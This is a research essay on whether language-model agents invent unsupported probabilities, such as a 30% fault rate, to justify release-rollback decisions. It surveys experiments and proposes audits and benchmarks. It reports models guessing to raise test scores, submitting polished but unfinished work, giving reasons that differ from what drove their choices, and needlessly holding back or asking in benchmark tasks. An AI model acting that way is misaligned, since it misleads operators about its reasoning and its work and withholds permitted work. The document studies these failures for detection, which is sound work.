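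Every model overestimated its chances of success, and many accepted too many jobs as a result. But Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were approximately rational given those estimates, and that the stated chance strongly predicted the decision. The models lost money mainly because their estimates were wrong, and a model that had ignored its estimate might have done better.

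However, after some failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the share of jobs it accepted to about half, while its stated chance of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, which is possible. If losing a dollar counts twice as much as winning one, the threshold for accepting is 2/3, so a model whose estimate falls from 70% to 65% should switch from accepting to declining. But they inferred the risk aversion from the same decisions it is supposed to explain. A model that had learned to decline more often for reasons unrelated to its stated probability would look risk-averse too. Varying the prize, which was always $1, would help to distinguish these explanations. Aggarwal's market panels similarly made models far more willing to forecast while their stated probabilities stayed close to 50%.

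### When does the decision settle?

If a model chooses first and justifies afterwards, its choice should be detectable before its reasoning is complete. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model, settled on a choice. The model moved through a maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it pick a direction at once. They treated a choice as settled once the forced answer stopped changing.

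Across 1,276 decisions, the median choice settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the model also announced its choice in the text, and the forced answer had almost always settled before the announcement, typically more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. Some of the reasoning after the choice settled could be after-the-fact justification, or it could be checking that would have changed the choice if the check had failed.

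Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings, for example whether there was a wall directly to its left. They examined 682 changes in its preferred direction, and at least one of six such answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of them (2.1%). In three illustrative failures, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

The 2.1% doesn't show that beliefs hardly affect actions, because the whole maze was visible throughout and the hard part was planning a route. An agent can find a better route without learning anything new about the walls. The measure also excludes changes in confidence, so a model that went from 60% to 90% sure of a correct answer would count as not having changed its belief.

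The written reasoning affected the choice. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to it asserting that the model's second choice was correct, then forced the model to answer. When the model had been less than 70% likely to pick the direction it eventually took, it switched to the suggested one every time. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead changed the answer less than 10% of the time. An invented probability might likewise steer a decision if it appeared early enough in the reasoning, and matter less once the model had settled on a choice.

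In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the reasons models give for their choices with the reasons inferred from those choices. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They then named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each language model's choices in 400 problems and used it to predict the choices in 100 new ones.

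The predictions matched 80.4% of the choices, so the models were weighing the attributes fairly consistently. But the attribute the language model named as decisive matched the one the statistical model identified only 61.0% of the time. Some disagreements occurred when two attributes were nearly tied. When one attribute clearly outweighed the others, the language model and the statistical model disagreed in only 11% of cases.

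Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named as its reason differed from the one inferred from its past choices, and removed one attribute from the description. Removing the inferred attribute changed the decision 59.2% of the time and removing the named one changed it 36.0% of the time, so the named attribute had some influence, but less than the inferred one.

The models were small and the task involved no probabilities, so the result supports only by analogy the idea that stated probabilities justify decisions after the fact. A model that cites safety as the reason for its choice when efficacy had more influence might also cite a 30% risk when habit had more influence.

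### Is there a belief behind the number?

Asking whether a model's probability came before its decision assumes that the model has something like a credence, or degree of belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that nobody has established this. They distinguish the behaviourist view, that a credence is a number summarising consistent choices, as in Savage's theorem, from the mentalist view, that it is a real state of mind that helps to cause behaviour. They think researchers who write about a model's confidence generally have the mentalist view in mind, because these researchers hope to learn how the model works or to make it honest about its own state.

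Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences in this sense, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. A model's reports of its confidence are weak evidence, since a system trained to imitate human writing could produce "I'm 75% sure" even if nothing inside it corresponded to the 75%. Researchers can also use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a statement it is processing is true. This shows that the model contains information about truth, but not that it holds the information as a degree of belief. Keeling and Street observe that the same prediction would be possible if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

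Even if language models have credences, the probabilities they state may not match them. A model picks each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so it could say 75% now and 60% the next time. Users can make its output more or less predictable by changing a setting called temperature, which presumably has nothing to do with any credences the model has. Asking many times at the temperature used in training would remove some of the distortion, but Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers reflect a credence.

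The argument from the lottery shows that a single report is imprecise, but an imprecise thermometer still measures temperature. Smolin and Wilder treat a stated probability as a noisy measurement of this kind, and for strong models it predicted decisions well. They discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if assuming that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well enough. An interpretationist could take their results as good evidence that strong models have beliefs, at least in such tasks. A mentalist could accept all the results and reply that the models only behave as if they had beliefs. Freedman and Toni argue only for a weaker notion, superficial belief, by which they mean stable patterns in a model's choices that the model can only partly report.

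An operator doesn't need to settle much of this. A stated 30% is useful if it predicts what an agent will do under new payoffs, regardless of the agent's internal state, though even a sincere 30% can be invented.

### Decisions without a right probability

Most of these experiments gave the models evidence that determined a probability or was at least relevant to one, such as test results, tables of outcomes or the transcript of a game. This shared evidence may be why a model's stated probability and its decision agree across separate conversations. The original rollback record, with 55 unchecked releases, gives no reason to prefer 30% to 45%, so a model might well write 30% in one conversation and act as if the chance were 45% in another.

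Stated probabilities vary even when there is evidence. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the passages. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities given after the same passage than from those given after a different one. An invented probability may therefore depend heavily on one run of reasoning, and a number given in a new conversation could be a poor guide to what the agent acted on.

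Some of the tests also stop working when there is too little evidence. If the input contains no information about the outcome, neither do the model's decisions, so the model would pass the sufficiency test however arbitrary its numbers were. The regret decomposition requires the true probability, which the rollback record only narrows to between 0.05 and 0.6. An agent that says 30% and leaves the release in place has a residual of 0, because it acted on its number. Its belief loss is 0 if the true chance is at most 0.4 but rises to 20 if the true chance is 0.6, and the record is consistent with both. Smolin and Wilder's approach would still work, since it only compares a model's answers with one another. But a model that invented a probability and acted on it consistently under every set of payoffs would get an excellent result.

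The programming jobs come closest to the case of the invented 30%, because no prompt contained the model's chance of success. The models had some relevant knowledge, since most could tell easier jobs from harder ones better than chance. But they overestimated their chances of success, and their decisions followed those estimates. If invented fault rates work the same way, they influence the agent's decision.

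The experiments with Qwen3-8B and the maze suggest that a stated probability is more likely to drive the decision when it appears before the model has settled on an action. In the constructed rollback answer, the 30% comes before the decision, but this doesn't show that it produced the decision, because an agent that reasons before replying may have chosen before writing the first sentence.

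## Why would a model supply a number?

An agent that had already decided to leave the release in place could justify the decision with either "30%" or "the risk seems low", so the need for a justification doesn't explain why it would write a number. At least five other explanations are possible, concerning how developers score models, what models learn from their training text, what people request in prompts, how lengthy tasks end, and how agents pass results to one another. Several could apply to the same reply. Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which no probability was missing, so all five are still hypotheses about invented probabilities.

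### Scores that reward guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

Expected score from guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Expected score from "I don't know" = 0

If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores better on average by guessing whenever its guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models are scored this way, and that developers who optimise models for them end up with models that guess. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right,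 so it still scores better on average than admitting ignorance. They also observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". An answer of "30%" is likewise more specific than "somewhere between 5% and 60%".

A follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how such scores could influence developers. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 factual questions. They then added a filter in which each model answered twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two inconsistent. For Grok 4, the filter cut wrong answers from about 47% of the questions to 15%. It also cut right answers from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

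This shows what the scores favour, but not what made the models guess. Training experiments come closer to showing the cause. In *KARL* (2026), researchers trained models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The models became more accurate and stopped abstaining entirely. When a wrong answer lost a point and abstaining scored 0, models often abstained on every question. In *Train for Truth* (2025), a model trained with full credit for either being right or expressing uncertainty abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that changing the reward for abstaining shifts the balance between right and wrong answers. These results are good evidence that rewards can create or remove guessing about facts.

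It is less clear that tests that reward guessing explain invented probabilities. A grader can mark a birthday wrong, but can't mark "30%" wrong from the outcome of one release, so a test has to reward the number indirectly. It might include textbook exercises that have an exact probability as the answer and give no credit for a range. Or it might mark only the action, which rewards the agent for committing to a decision but gives it no reason to make up a figure. A test that scored the probabilities would encourage the model to give a number, though not a bold one. If a refusal counted as the worst possible Brier score, which is 1, a model could always get 0.25 by saying 50%.

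*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that errors need not come from random guessing, since models also repeat common human misconceptions. A model might write 30% because similar alerts in its training text came with figures like that. Models can also abstain when a prompt lets them. Aggarwal's models, for example, rarely forecast a stock's direction when they saw the question with no data. The scoring hypothesis would be doubtful if models wrote unsupported probabilities just as often after training that gave credit for "I don't know", or before any training on scored tasks.

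### A habit of calculating

Before that kind of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In that text, a passage that sets out a choice with exact payoffs is often a textbook exercise, which usually gives every probability the reader needs. A model that has learned this pattern might treat the rollback decision as another exercise and fill in the missing probability.

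Kalai and colleagues describe how a model that only continues text will tend to put a date after "Adam Kalai was born on", whether or not his birthday was in its training text. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, such a model should make up at least about 20% of birthdays. Similarly, a number is almost the only natural continuation of "the chance of a fault is about". But the birthday result concerns facts with one right answer, so we can't infer from it how often a model will make up a fault rate.

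*Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) provides some direct evidence of a pull towards calculation. Araya used a puzzle for schoolchildren in which a girl has left a card in one of three books, one of them next to a cat. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't. The cat says the card is not next to it, and the task is to say where the card is most likely to be.

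Children can solve this by counting cases. In 90 cases out of 100, the card is next to the cat, and the cat falsely says it isn't in 18 of them. In the other 10 cases, the cat truthfully says the card isn't there 9 times. So 18 of the cat's 27 denials are lies, and when it says the card isn't there, the probability that the card is there is 2/3.

In February 2025, Araya gave the puzzle to Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. None counted cases unprompted. He then asked them to count cases, to use plastic blocks for the cases, and finally to colour the blocks. They did so inconsistently and kept returning to percentages, and two also used Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. On one version, R1 wrote over 7,000 words, repeatedly switching between methods. Araya reports a clear bias towards the language of probability, but no hallucinations.

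This is a small study of three models and one puzzle, with only one or two runs of each version. The puzzle supplies every probability needed to choose the right book, so Bayes' theorem can solve it. The results suggest that models stick to a familiar method when someone asks for another, but they don't show that models make up missing inputs in order to use that method.

One of R1's answers comes closer to that. When Araya asked it to count cases, it gave the book next to the cat a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The 50% is a miscalculation, since the clues imply 67%, and the final answer didn't explain it. But the clues don't determine how the remaining probability divides between the other two books, so the model added the equal split itself. This didn't affect the choice, because the book next to the cat is the best bet however the rest divides.

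A learned pattern can also override what a prompt says. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, as people usually do for short distances, although the car has to get there too. The researchers wrote 500 everyday questions with similarly tempting wrong answers, and error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Exact payoffs may work like the 50 metres, by prompting a familiar calculation that distracts from the missing fault rate. This is only an analogy, and the researchers built their questions from a database of word associations, not from counts of what was in the models' training text.

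There is also evidence against a general habit of calculating. The models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* usually worked out expected values when the prompt gave the odds, but rarely when they would have had to supply the probability themselves. Newer models that reason at length may calculate more. To test whether models invent numbers because a prompt resembles a textbook exercise, a researcher could present the rollback decision once as an exam question and once as a message between colleagues, with the same facts in both. If models made up a fault rate equally often in both versions, the resemblance would not be the cause.

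### Forms that require a number

Developers often want software to read an agent's answer, so they ask for it in fixed fields. Here is a constructed example:

```
{
  "action": "leave_in_place",
  "fault_probability": 0.3
}
```

If the developer makes the second field a required number between 0 and 1, the agent can't enter "unknown" or "0.05 to 0.6". It also can't use 0 or 0.5 to mean that the value is missing, because every entry the software accepts is a specific probability. An entry of 0 means that a fault is impossible, and 0.5 means even odds.

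Some systems enforce the format by blocking any output that would break it. Suppose that without blocking, a model would enter "unknown" 70% of the time, 0.3 in 15% of cases, 0.5 in 10% and 0.4 in 5%. If the system blocks "unknown" and scales up the rest in proportion, the model enters 0.3 half the time, 0.5 a third of the time and 0.4 the rest. A model that would usually have entered "unknown" now always gives a number because of the developer's form, and an operator who reads 0.3 can't tell that this happened.

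Prompts can have the same effect, though a milder one. The birthday prompt told the model how to write the date but not how to say that it didn't know. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed an agent with incomplete evidence to "still provide the best answer but do not invent unsupported facts". An agent can't easily follow both instructions if it needs an unsupported figure to reach its best answer.

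The closest evidence on probabilities comes from a model that Aggarwal trained. It gave confident forecasts without evidence under a format that required a figure, though its training examples may have been the cause instead. On factual questions, Moon found that models abstained far more often when the prompt named abstention as a possible reply. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt explicitly told them to abstain if they lacked evidence, they gave no unsupported answers, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

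A required field can't explain a number in ordinary prose, such as the 30% in the constructed rollback answer. To measure the effect of the format, a researcher could give a model the same decision with a required field, an optional field, and no field. If unsupported figures appeared equally often in all three versions, the format would explain very little.

### Pressure to finish

An agent near the end of a long task may submit work that looks complete but isn't. In *Polished but Unresolved*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal state that accompanies this behavior. They had Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, plan trips with search tools under fixed requirements such as a budget. They compared three kinds of moment: just before the model submitted a polished plan that failed many requirements, just before it submitted one that met them, and while it was still working on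 unmet requirements.

Researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to pick out the bad submissions. In tests, a bad submission scored higher than a randomly chosen moment of the other two kinds about 92% of the time. The figure was 89% against good submissions alone, so the probe wasn't just detecting that the model was about to submit.

Chen and colleagues call this state late-stage pressure. The name is an interpretation, since the probe might be picking up signs that a plan is going badly. To test whether the state affects behaviour, they weakened it by subtracting the average difference in internal activity between bad and good submissions as the model began its next action. At moments that had led to premature submission, the model then kept working 38% of the time, up from 28%, and the average score for the plans rose from 0.21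 to 0.25. Strengthening the state by adding the difference lowered the score to 0.17 but hardly changed how often the model kept working, which was 27% of the time.

Plain text had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a note that listed the unmet requirements and matched each to a next step, the model kept working in 87% of cases. The note may have relieved the pressure, as the probe's scores suggest, or the model may have lost track of the unmet requirements and carried on once the note listed them. Chen and colleagues say that the state is not a complete explanation, and that lost context or missing evidence could also cause early submission.

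An agent under this kind of pressure might put a 30% fault rate in a decision memo because the memo would look unfinished if it said "fault rate unknown". But the study didn't measure stated probabilities. Its agents could also have met more of the requirements by working longer, whereas more searching can't reveal the condition of 55 releases that nobody checked. If the hypothesis is right, an agent should make up a fault rate more often at the end of a long task than in a single short reply with the same information. If it does so just as often in the short reply, late-stage pressure isn't necessary for the behavior.

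### Caveats lost between steps

A number can also lose its caveats after an agent writes it. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent chooses among three search queries. It gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. It sends the first query both times, so the search tool receives the same words even though the agent is much less certain in the second case. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, is about 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 in the second, almost the maximum for three options. Shi and colleagues call it confidence laundering when a shaky decision reaches the next step in a form that looks reliable.

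Here is how it could happen in the rollback case:

1. One agent reads the alert and writes, "My guess is a 30% chance of a real fault, but nobody checked most of the earlier releases."
2. A second agent summarises this in a ticket as "Estimated fault probability: 30%".
3. A third agent reads the ticket, compares an expected loss of 30 with the 40 for a rollback, and leaves the release in place because "the estimated fault probability is below the threshold".

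The first agent's guess of 30% was not an invented probability in the sense used here, because the agent said it had no support for the figure. The guess became one when the second agent put it in the ticket without that caveat, although the second agent didn't make up a figure. The third agent reasoned correctly from what it read. Its reliance on the figure is plausible, because models in the coin experiments by Li and colleagues gave a lot of weight to a bare reported probability. A single agent could go through the same steps by summarising its own notes and rereading them later.

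Shi and colleagues tested how well a model can convey its uncertainty to the next agent. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times using web search, and they counted it as uncertain when its answers varied widely in meaning. They then tried to predict this uncertainty from what the model might pass on. The answer combined with the model's internal activity gave better predictions than the answer alone, or the answer with a confidence score or a verbal description of the doubt. This supports the claim that an answer alone leaves out information, but it doesn't show that the next agent will act on a bad guess. They also report that several models were less overconfident about earlier results when they received a signal of uncertainty, which is more relevant here. Neither test followed a made-up probability through a chain of agents.

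Lost caveats can explain an unsupported figure only if the figure originally had a caveat. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested rarely added one when they answered incomplete questions. If agents are equally unlikely to mention that a probability is missing, lost caveats explain few unsupported figures. Checking the logs of the agents' messages for a caveat where each figure first appears could settle this.

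### How directly have researchers tested each explanation?

The table ranks the explanations by how close the evidence above comes to testing them on probabilities, with the closest first. The last column lists experiments that changed the supposed cause, whether or not the task involved probabilities.

| Explanation | Nearest evidence on probabilities | Experiments that changed the supposed cause |
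|---|---|---|
| Required number | Aggarwal's trained model gave unsupported figures when the format required one | Prompts that did or didn't name abstention, on factual questions |
| Lost caveats | Li and colleagues found that models gave a bare probability the weight of many coin tosses | With and without a signal of uncertainty, on earlier models' results |
| Habit of calculating | Araya found a pull towards percentages, with the needed odds supplied | None |
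| Rewards for guessing | None | Different training rewards, on factual questions |
| Pressure to finish | None | Changes to internal activity and added notes, on travel plans |

The top three explanations are close. I put the required-number explanation first only because Aggarwal's questions, unlike the coin problems and Araya's puzzle, had no supportable answer other than about 50%. If I ranked the explanations by the strength of their causal evidence, rewards for guessing would come first, because changing the reward made abstention disappear in one experiment and become dominant in another. Pressure to finish would still rank low, because adding the supposed cause barely changed how often the model stopped early.

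## How can an invented probability be detected?

When an operator reads that a fault has a 30% chance of being real, they usually can't tell whether the figure came from a form, a habit or an earlier agent's guess. They can still check what supports the figure and whether the decision depends on it.

### Tracing every figure to a source

The audit described here is a proposal. It follows from the definitions in the earlier sections and comes with no measured error rate.

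1. List every probability in the answer, including those in words ("unlikely") and those hidden inside an expected loss.
2. Trace each one to the input, a calculation or a named source. Redo the calculations, and open the sources to see whether they contain the figure.
3. Mark the rest as unsupported, along with anything the agent calculated from them.
4. Work out what range the evidence allows for each marked figure, and see whether any combination of values within those ranges reverses the decision.
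5. Give the agent the same evidence with different payoffs, and see whether its probabilities change.

Suppose that in the rollback case a real fault does damage only if the on-call engineer misses it. Here is a constructed answer for an auditor to work on:

> Engineers found real faults in 5 of the 45 releases they checked, or 11%. The alert pattern suggests about a 30% chance that this fault is real, and the on-call engineer has an even chance of missing it. Leaving the release in place therefore has an expected loss of 15, compared with 40 for a rollback.

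| Figure | What the auditor finds | Mark | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5 divided by 45, both in the record | Supported, for checked releases only | Not needed |
| 30% | A mention of "the alert pattern", with no count of similar alerts | Unsupported | 5% to 60% |
| "An even chance" | Nothing in the input | Unsupported | 0% to 100% |
| Expected loss of 15 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, correctly worked out | Unsupported, because its inputs are | 0 to 60 |

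The 30% is the easiest to miss, because "the alert pattern" looks like a source. An auditor can ask what the alert would need to have contained for the figure to be 45% instead. If nobody can answer, the phrase doesn't support the figure.

An auditor has to vary the unsupported figures together. If the chance of a fault rises from 30% to 60% and the engineer's chance of missing it stays at 50%, the expected loss is 30, and the agent should keep the release. If the engineer is certain to miss the fault and the chance of a fault stays at 30%, the expected loss is again 30. An auditor who changed one figure at a time would conclude that the decision to keep the release was safe. But with both figures at the top of their ranges, the expected loss is 60, and the agent should roll back.

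If a rollback cost 70, no allowed combination would reverse the decision. The 30% probability would still be invented, but the operator could accept the recommendation without relying on it.

The ranges are the weak part of this audit because an auditor can invent them as easily as an agent can. Each range needs a reason that others can check. Allowing 0% to 100% for everything would not solve the problem, because almost every decision would then look as if it could go either way.

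### False alarms

An audit like this will sometimes flag legitimate figures, such as the midpoint of 0.325, which was openly labelled as an assumption. The auditor should list such figures separately but still test whether the decision depends on them. The label also has to appear in the recommendation. If the agent writes "assume 30%" at the top of a long memo and "the risk is below the threshold" at the end, an operator who reads only the end will be misled.

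Illustrative calculations also contain figures without sources. An agent might work out the expected loss at 20% and at 50% to show where the decision changes, much as Qwen3-8B tried two interest rates in the example above. If the recommendation still follows after the auditor removes the figure, the figure was only an illustration.

A probability based on sound background knowledge can be hard to tell from an invented one. A model may give a good estimate of a smoker's risk of cancer without naming any research, and may make up a source if an auditor asks for one. The auditor therefore has to look for a published rate independently. Until that search fails, it is fairer to label the estimate "unsourced" than "invented".

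For given error rates, the rarer invented probabilities are, the larger the share of an audit's flags that are false. Suppose 50 answers in 1,000 contain an invented probability, and an audit catches 45 of them but also flags 95 of the other 950. About two thirds of its 140 flags are then false, even though it classified 90% of each kind of answer correctly. A researcher could measure an audit's error rates by running it on answers whose figures have known origins, some planted without support and others taken from a record or a published table.

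### Changing the payoffs

In the last step of the audit, the operator keeps the record the same and changes the rollback loss from 40 to 20, as in the earlier comparison, and then to 60. The stated chance of a fault should not change, because the size of the loss is not evidence of a fault.

The exception is when a rollback has become more expensive because the release changed many databases, since the higher cost is then evidence about the release. The prompt should give a reason for the increase that is unrelated to the release, such as a change in what the hosting company charges.

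The cheaper rollback exposes an agent that has already decided to leave the release in place. The more expensive one exposes an agent that has already decided to roll back, because it has to raise its estimate above 60% to justify doing so. The record supports estimates only up to 60%, so at this cost a careful agent could leave the release in place without making an estimate.

A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence. If its estimates typically differ from their average by about 10 percentage points, two answers of 30% and 24% could easily differ by chance. If the operator collects 20 answers at each price, in separate conversations, a 6-point difference between the averages is just under two standard errors, which is borderline. With 80 answers at each price, the same difference is nearly four standard errors, and chance is a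 poor explanation.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* comes close to this test. The researchers took 200 cases from 20 datasets, such as whether a student would drop out. They asked six small models five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the models the same evidence with one of five pairs of costs, and asked for a probability and an action. The costs set thresholds ranging from 9% to 91%.

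Even a model that ignored the costs would show some change, because of the random variation in its answers. The researchers estimated how large the average change would be from this noise alone:

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the spread of single answers when payoffs are included, and σ_A is the spread when they are not. The 5 appears because the comparison uses an average of five answers. If both spreads are 10 points, the floor is about 8.7 points, so an average change of 9 points would be almost no evidence that payoffs affected the answers. The researchers report that the small models, before any training, did shift their stated probabilities when payoffs were included.

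This measure records the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't show that a model was justifying a choice. The model might be reacting to the digits in the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, added irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," to requests for stock forecasts. This made the forecasts of gpt-oss-120b less consistent with one another. As a control for the payoff test, the operator could multiply both losses by the same number, which changes the digits but not the threshold. If the estimate still changes, the model isn't changing it to justify an action.

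Changing other irrelevant details can also reveal an invented probability. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models guess which of two urns someone had drawn a coloured chip from. Another participant drew from the same urn and reported a colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The prompt left out that figure, so the models had to estimate the participant's reliability themselves. One model configuration gave an estimate of 50% in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the participant as Black, and in 9% when it described the participant as white. Nothing else differed, so the evidence can't explain the gap.

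Setting the reliability at 50% discards the participant's report, though it may look like a refusal to judge. Suppose the urns are equally likely, one has 80% red chips and the other 20%, and the participant reports red. The chance of the mostly red urn rises to 68% if the participant's reliability is 80%, but stays at 50% if it is 50%.

An estimate that passes all these tests can still be invented. Andrews and Sarkar found that gpt-oss-120b gave the same answer in all five attempts for 95% of their questions, even though its answers to different questions often contradicted one another.

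### Questions with no correct probability

To count inventions across models, a researcher needs questions for which any precise probability would be unsupported. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, set out three criteria for such questions while building a test of whether longer reasoning makes answers worse:

- No true distribution exists to check the answer against. In practice, a panel of experts could not construct a defensible base rate.
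- Models do not share a substantive answer. Bogdan put each multiple-choice question to four models, five times each. A question passed if the most common substantive answer made up less than 80% of the replies, or if at least 80% were some form of "cannot be determined".
- The question is rare or absent in training text. For questions about made-up things, Bogdan searched the web for the invented names.

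One of the resulting questions closely resembles the rollback case. Five firms each decide whether to pay $500,000 to join a safety standard. If at least three join, all five gain $1.2 million each. If fewer join, a regulator may impose an audit costing $1.5 million on each firm that stayed out, and there is no estimate of how likely that is. In a pilot, Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered that the choice couldn't be determined in all three attempts when the prompt asked only for an answer. It never gave that answer in 12 attempts when the prompt asked for reasoning. This is consistent with the idea that reasoning can lead a model to make an unsupported choice, but the result covers only one model and one question, and longer reasoning had the opposite effect on another question.

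The disagreement criterion is a doubtful test of missing evidence, because models can also disagree about a question that has an answer. One of Bogdan's questions asks whether the sequence 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on belongs to a made-up kind of sequence defined by an inequality. The sequence satisfies the inequality, so a model has good reason to answer yes, although the question also mentions an "order" that it never defines.

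Models can also agree when there is no evidence, because they learned from much of the same text. Bogdan had earlier asked which class of assets would be the first to lose half its value, and 94% of the replies chose commercial real estate. Bogdan attributed this agreement to a popular story in the financial press and replaced the question. That was reasonable for a study of contested questions, but a researcher looking for invented probabilities would want to keep the question. Aggarwal's models also mostly agreed about stock movements that nobody can predict. A filter that removes such cases also removes inventions that models share, and would make inventing probabilities look rarer than it is.

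The 80% rule is also imprecise. Twenty replies from four models are too few to reliably distinguish a true rate of 75% from one of 85%. Two of Bogdan's replacement questions passed in one sample and failed in another.

The criterion about base rates also has a gap. Bogdan planned to take about 25 of the 79 questions from forecasting projects such as Metaculus, where people publish probabilities. A model that repeated the forecasters' probability would have a source for it, even if the forecasters' evidence was weak.

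It may be better to write questions that deliberately omit information needed to determine the probability. In the rollback record, the range from 5% to 60% follows from the 55 unchecked releases, so it can be established without polling models. This is also only a proposal. Such questions are artificial, and a model might recognise them as exercises.

### Matched cases and needless questions

A test for invented probabilities needs settled cases as well as open ones, as in Aggarwal's second experiment. Two benchmarks pair cases where something that matters is missing with cases where the model should go ahead.

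*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,320 tasks on allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. In an apartment task, the model might not know which of two apartments a tenant prefers. If a third apartment is the group's best choice either way, the model should choose it. If the best choice depends on that preference, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the budget, asking about preferences won't help, so the model should propose relaxing a constraint.

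As with a credal set, the model can act if one action is acceptable under every remaining possibility. In this benchmark the possibilities are preferences and objectives; it doesn't test probabilities.

GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of tasks and handled both members of a pair correctly 85.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it should have acted. These made up half of all tasks, and it held back needlessly in about 14% of them. In the other half, it missed a necessary question or repair under 1% of the time. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors, 468 were also cases of holding back needlessly.

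The prompt's wording accounts for some of this. When the researchers described the required answer in more detail, Astra's score on a subset of pairs rose from 85.7% to 89.2%. Their content checks had also rejected all 720 of Astra's correct decisions to relax a constraint, because the replies left out a field that the original prompt hadn't consistently asked for. An automatic audit of probabilities could raise false alarms in the same way.

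*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests how language models treat facts missing from a record. In its central example, a record shows that a service passed its unit tests, and a rule allows deployment if the service also has approval. The record doesn't mention approval. If the record may be incomplete, the right answer is that nobody knows whether the service may be deployed. If it lists every approval, the service has none, and the answer is no. The researchers gave models 320 such cases under three rules for interpreting gaps: every gap means "unknown", every gap means "false", or a gap means "false" only for kinds of fact that the prompt lists as complete.

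The table gives averages over three runs. The middle column covers the 192 cases where the right answer depends on the rule. The last column comes from a version in which the model had to approve, deny or ask. It shows how often the model asked even though a complete record already justified a denial.

| Model | All answers correct | Right under all three rules | Asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
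| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 45.6% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 21.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.0% |

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal much of the problem. A program that always applied the same rule could score 70% or 90%, depending on the rule, yet would get none of the 192 cases right under all three. The prompts came from templates and stated the rule, so the results show whether models follow a stated rule, not whether they would infer it from an ordinary log.

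To tell whether a probability is invented, an auditor may need to know whether the log behind it is complete. Suppose the rollback log lists 5 of the 100 releases as faulty and 40 as sound, with no report on the other 55. If the log captures every fault, those 55 were sound, the fault rate is 5%, and an agent that uses 5% has calculated it. If the log has gaps, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 60%, and an agent that uses 5% has guessed the lowest possible value.

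A matched pair for invented probabilities could use the original record twice, with a rollback cost of 40 in one version and 70 in the other, and the model would pass only if it handled both correctly. At 40, the right decision depends on the missing fault rate, so the model should point out that the rate is missing. At 70, leaving the release in place is better at every allowed fault rate, so the model should do that without asking for the rate.

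### Bets that guarantee a loss

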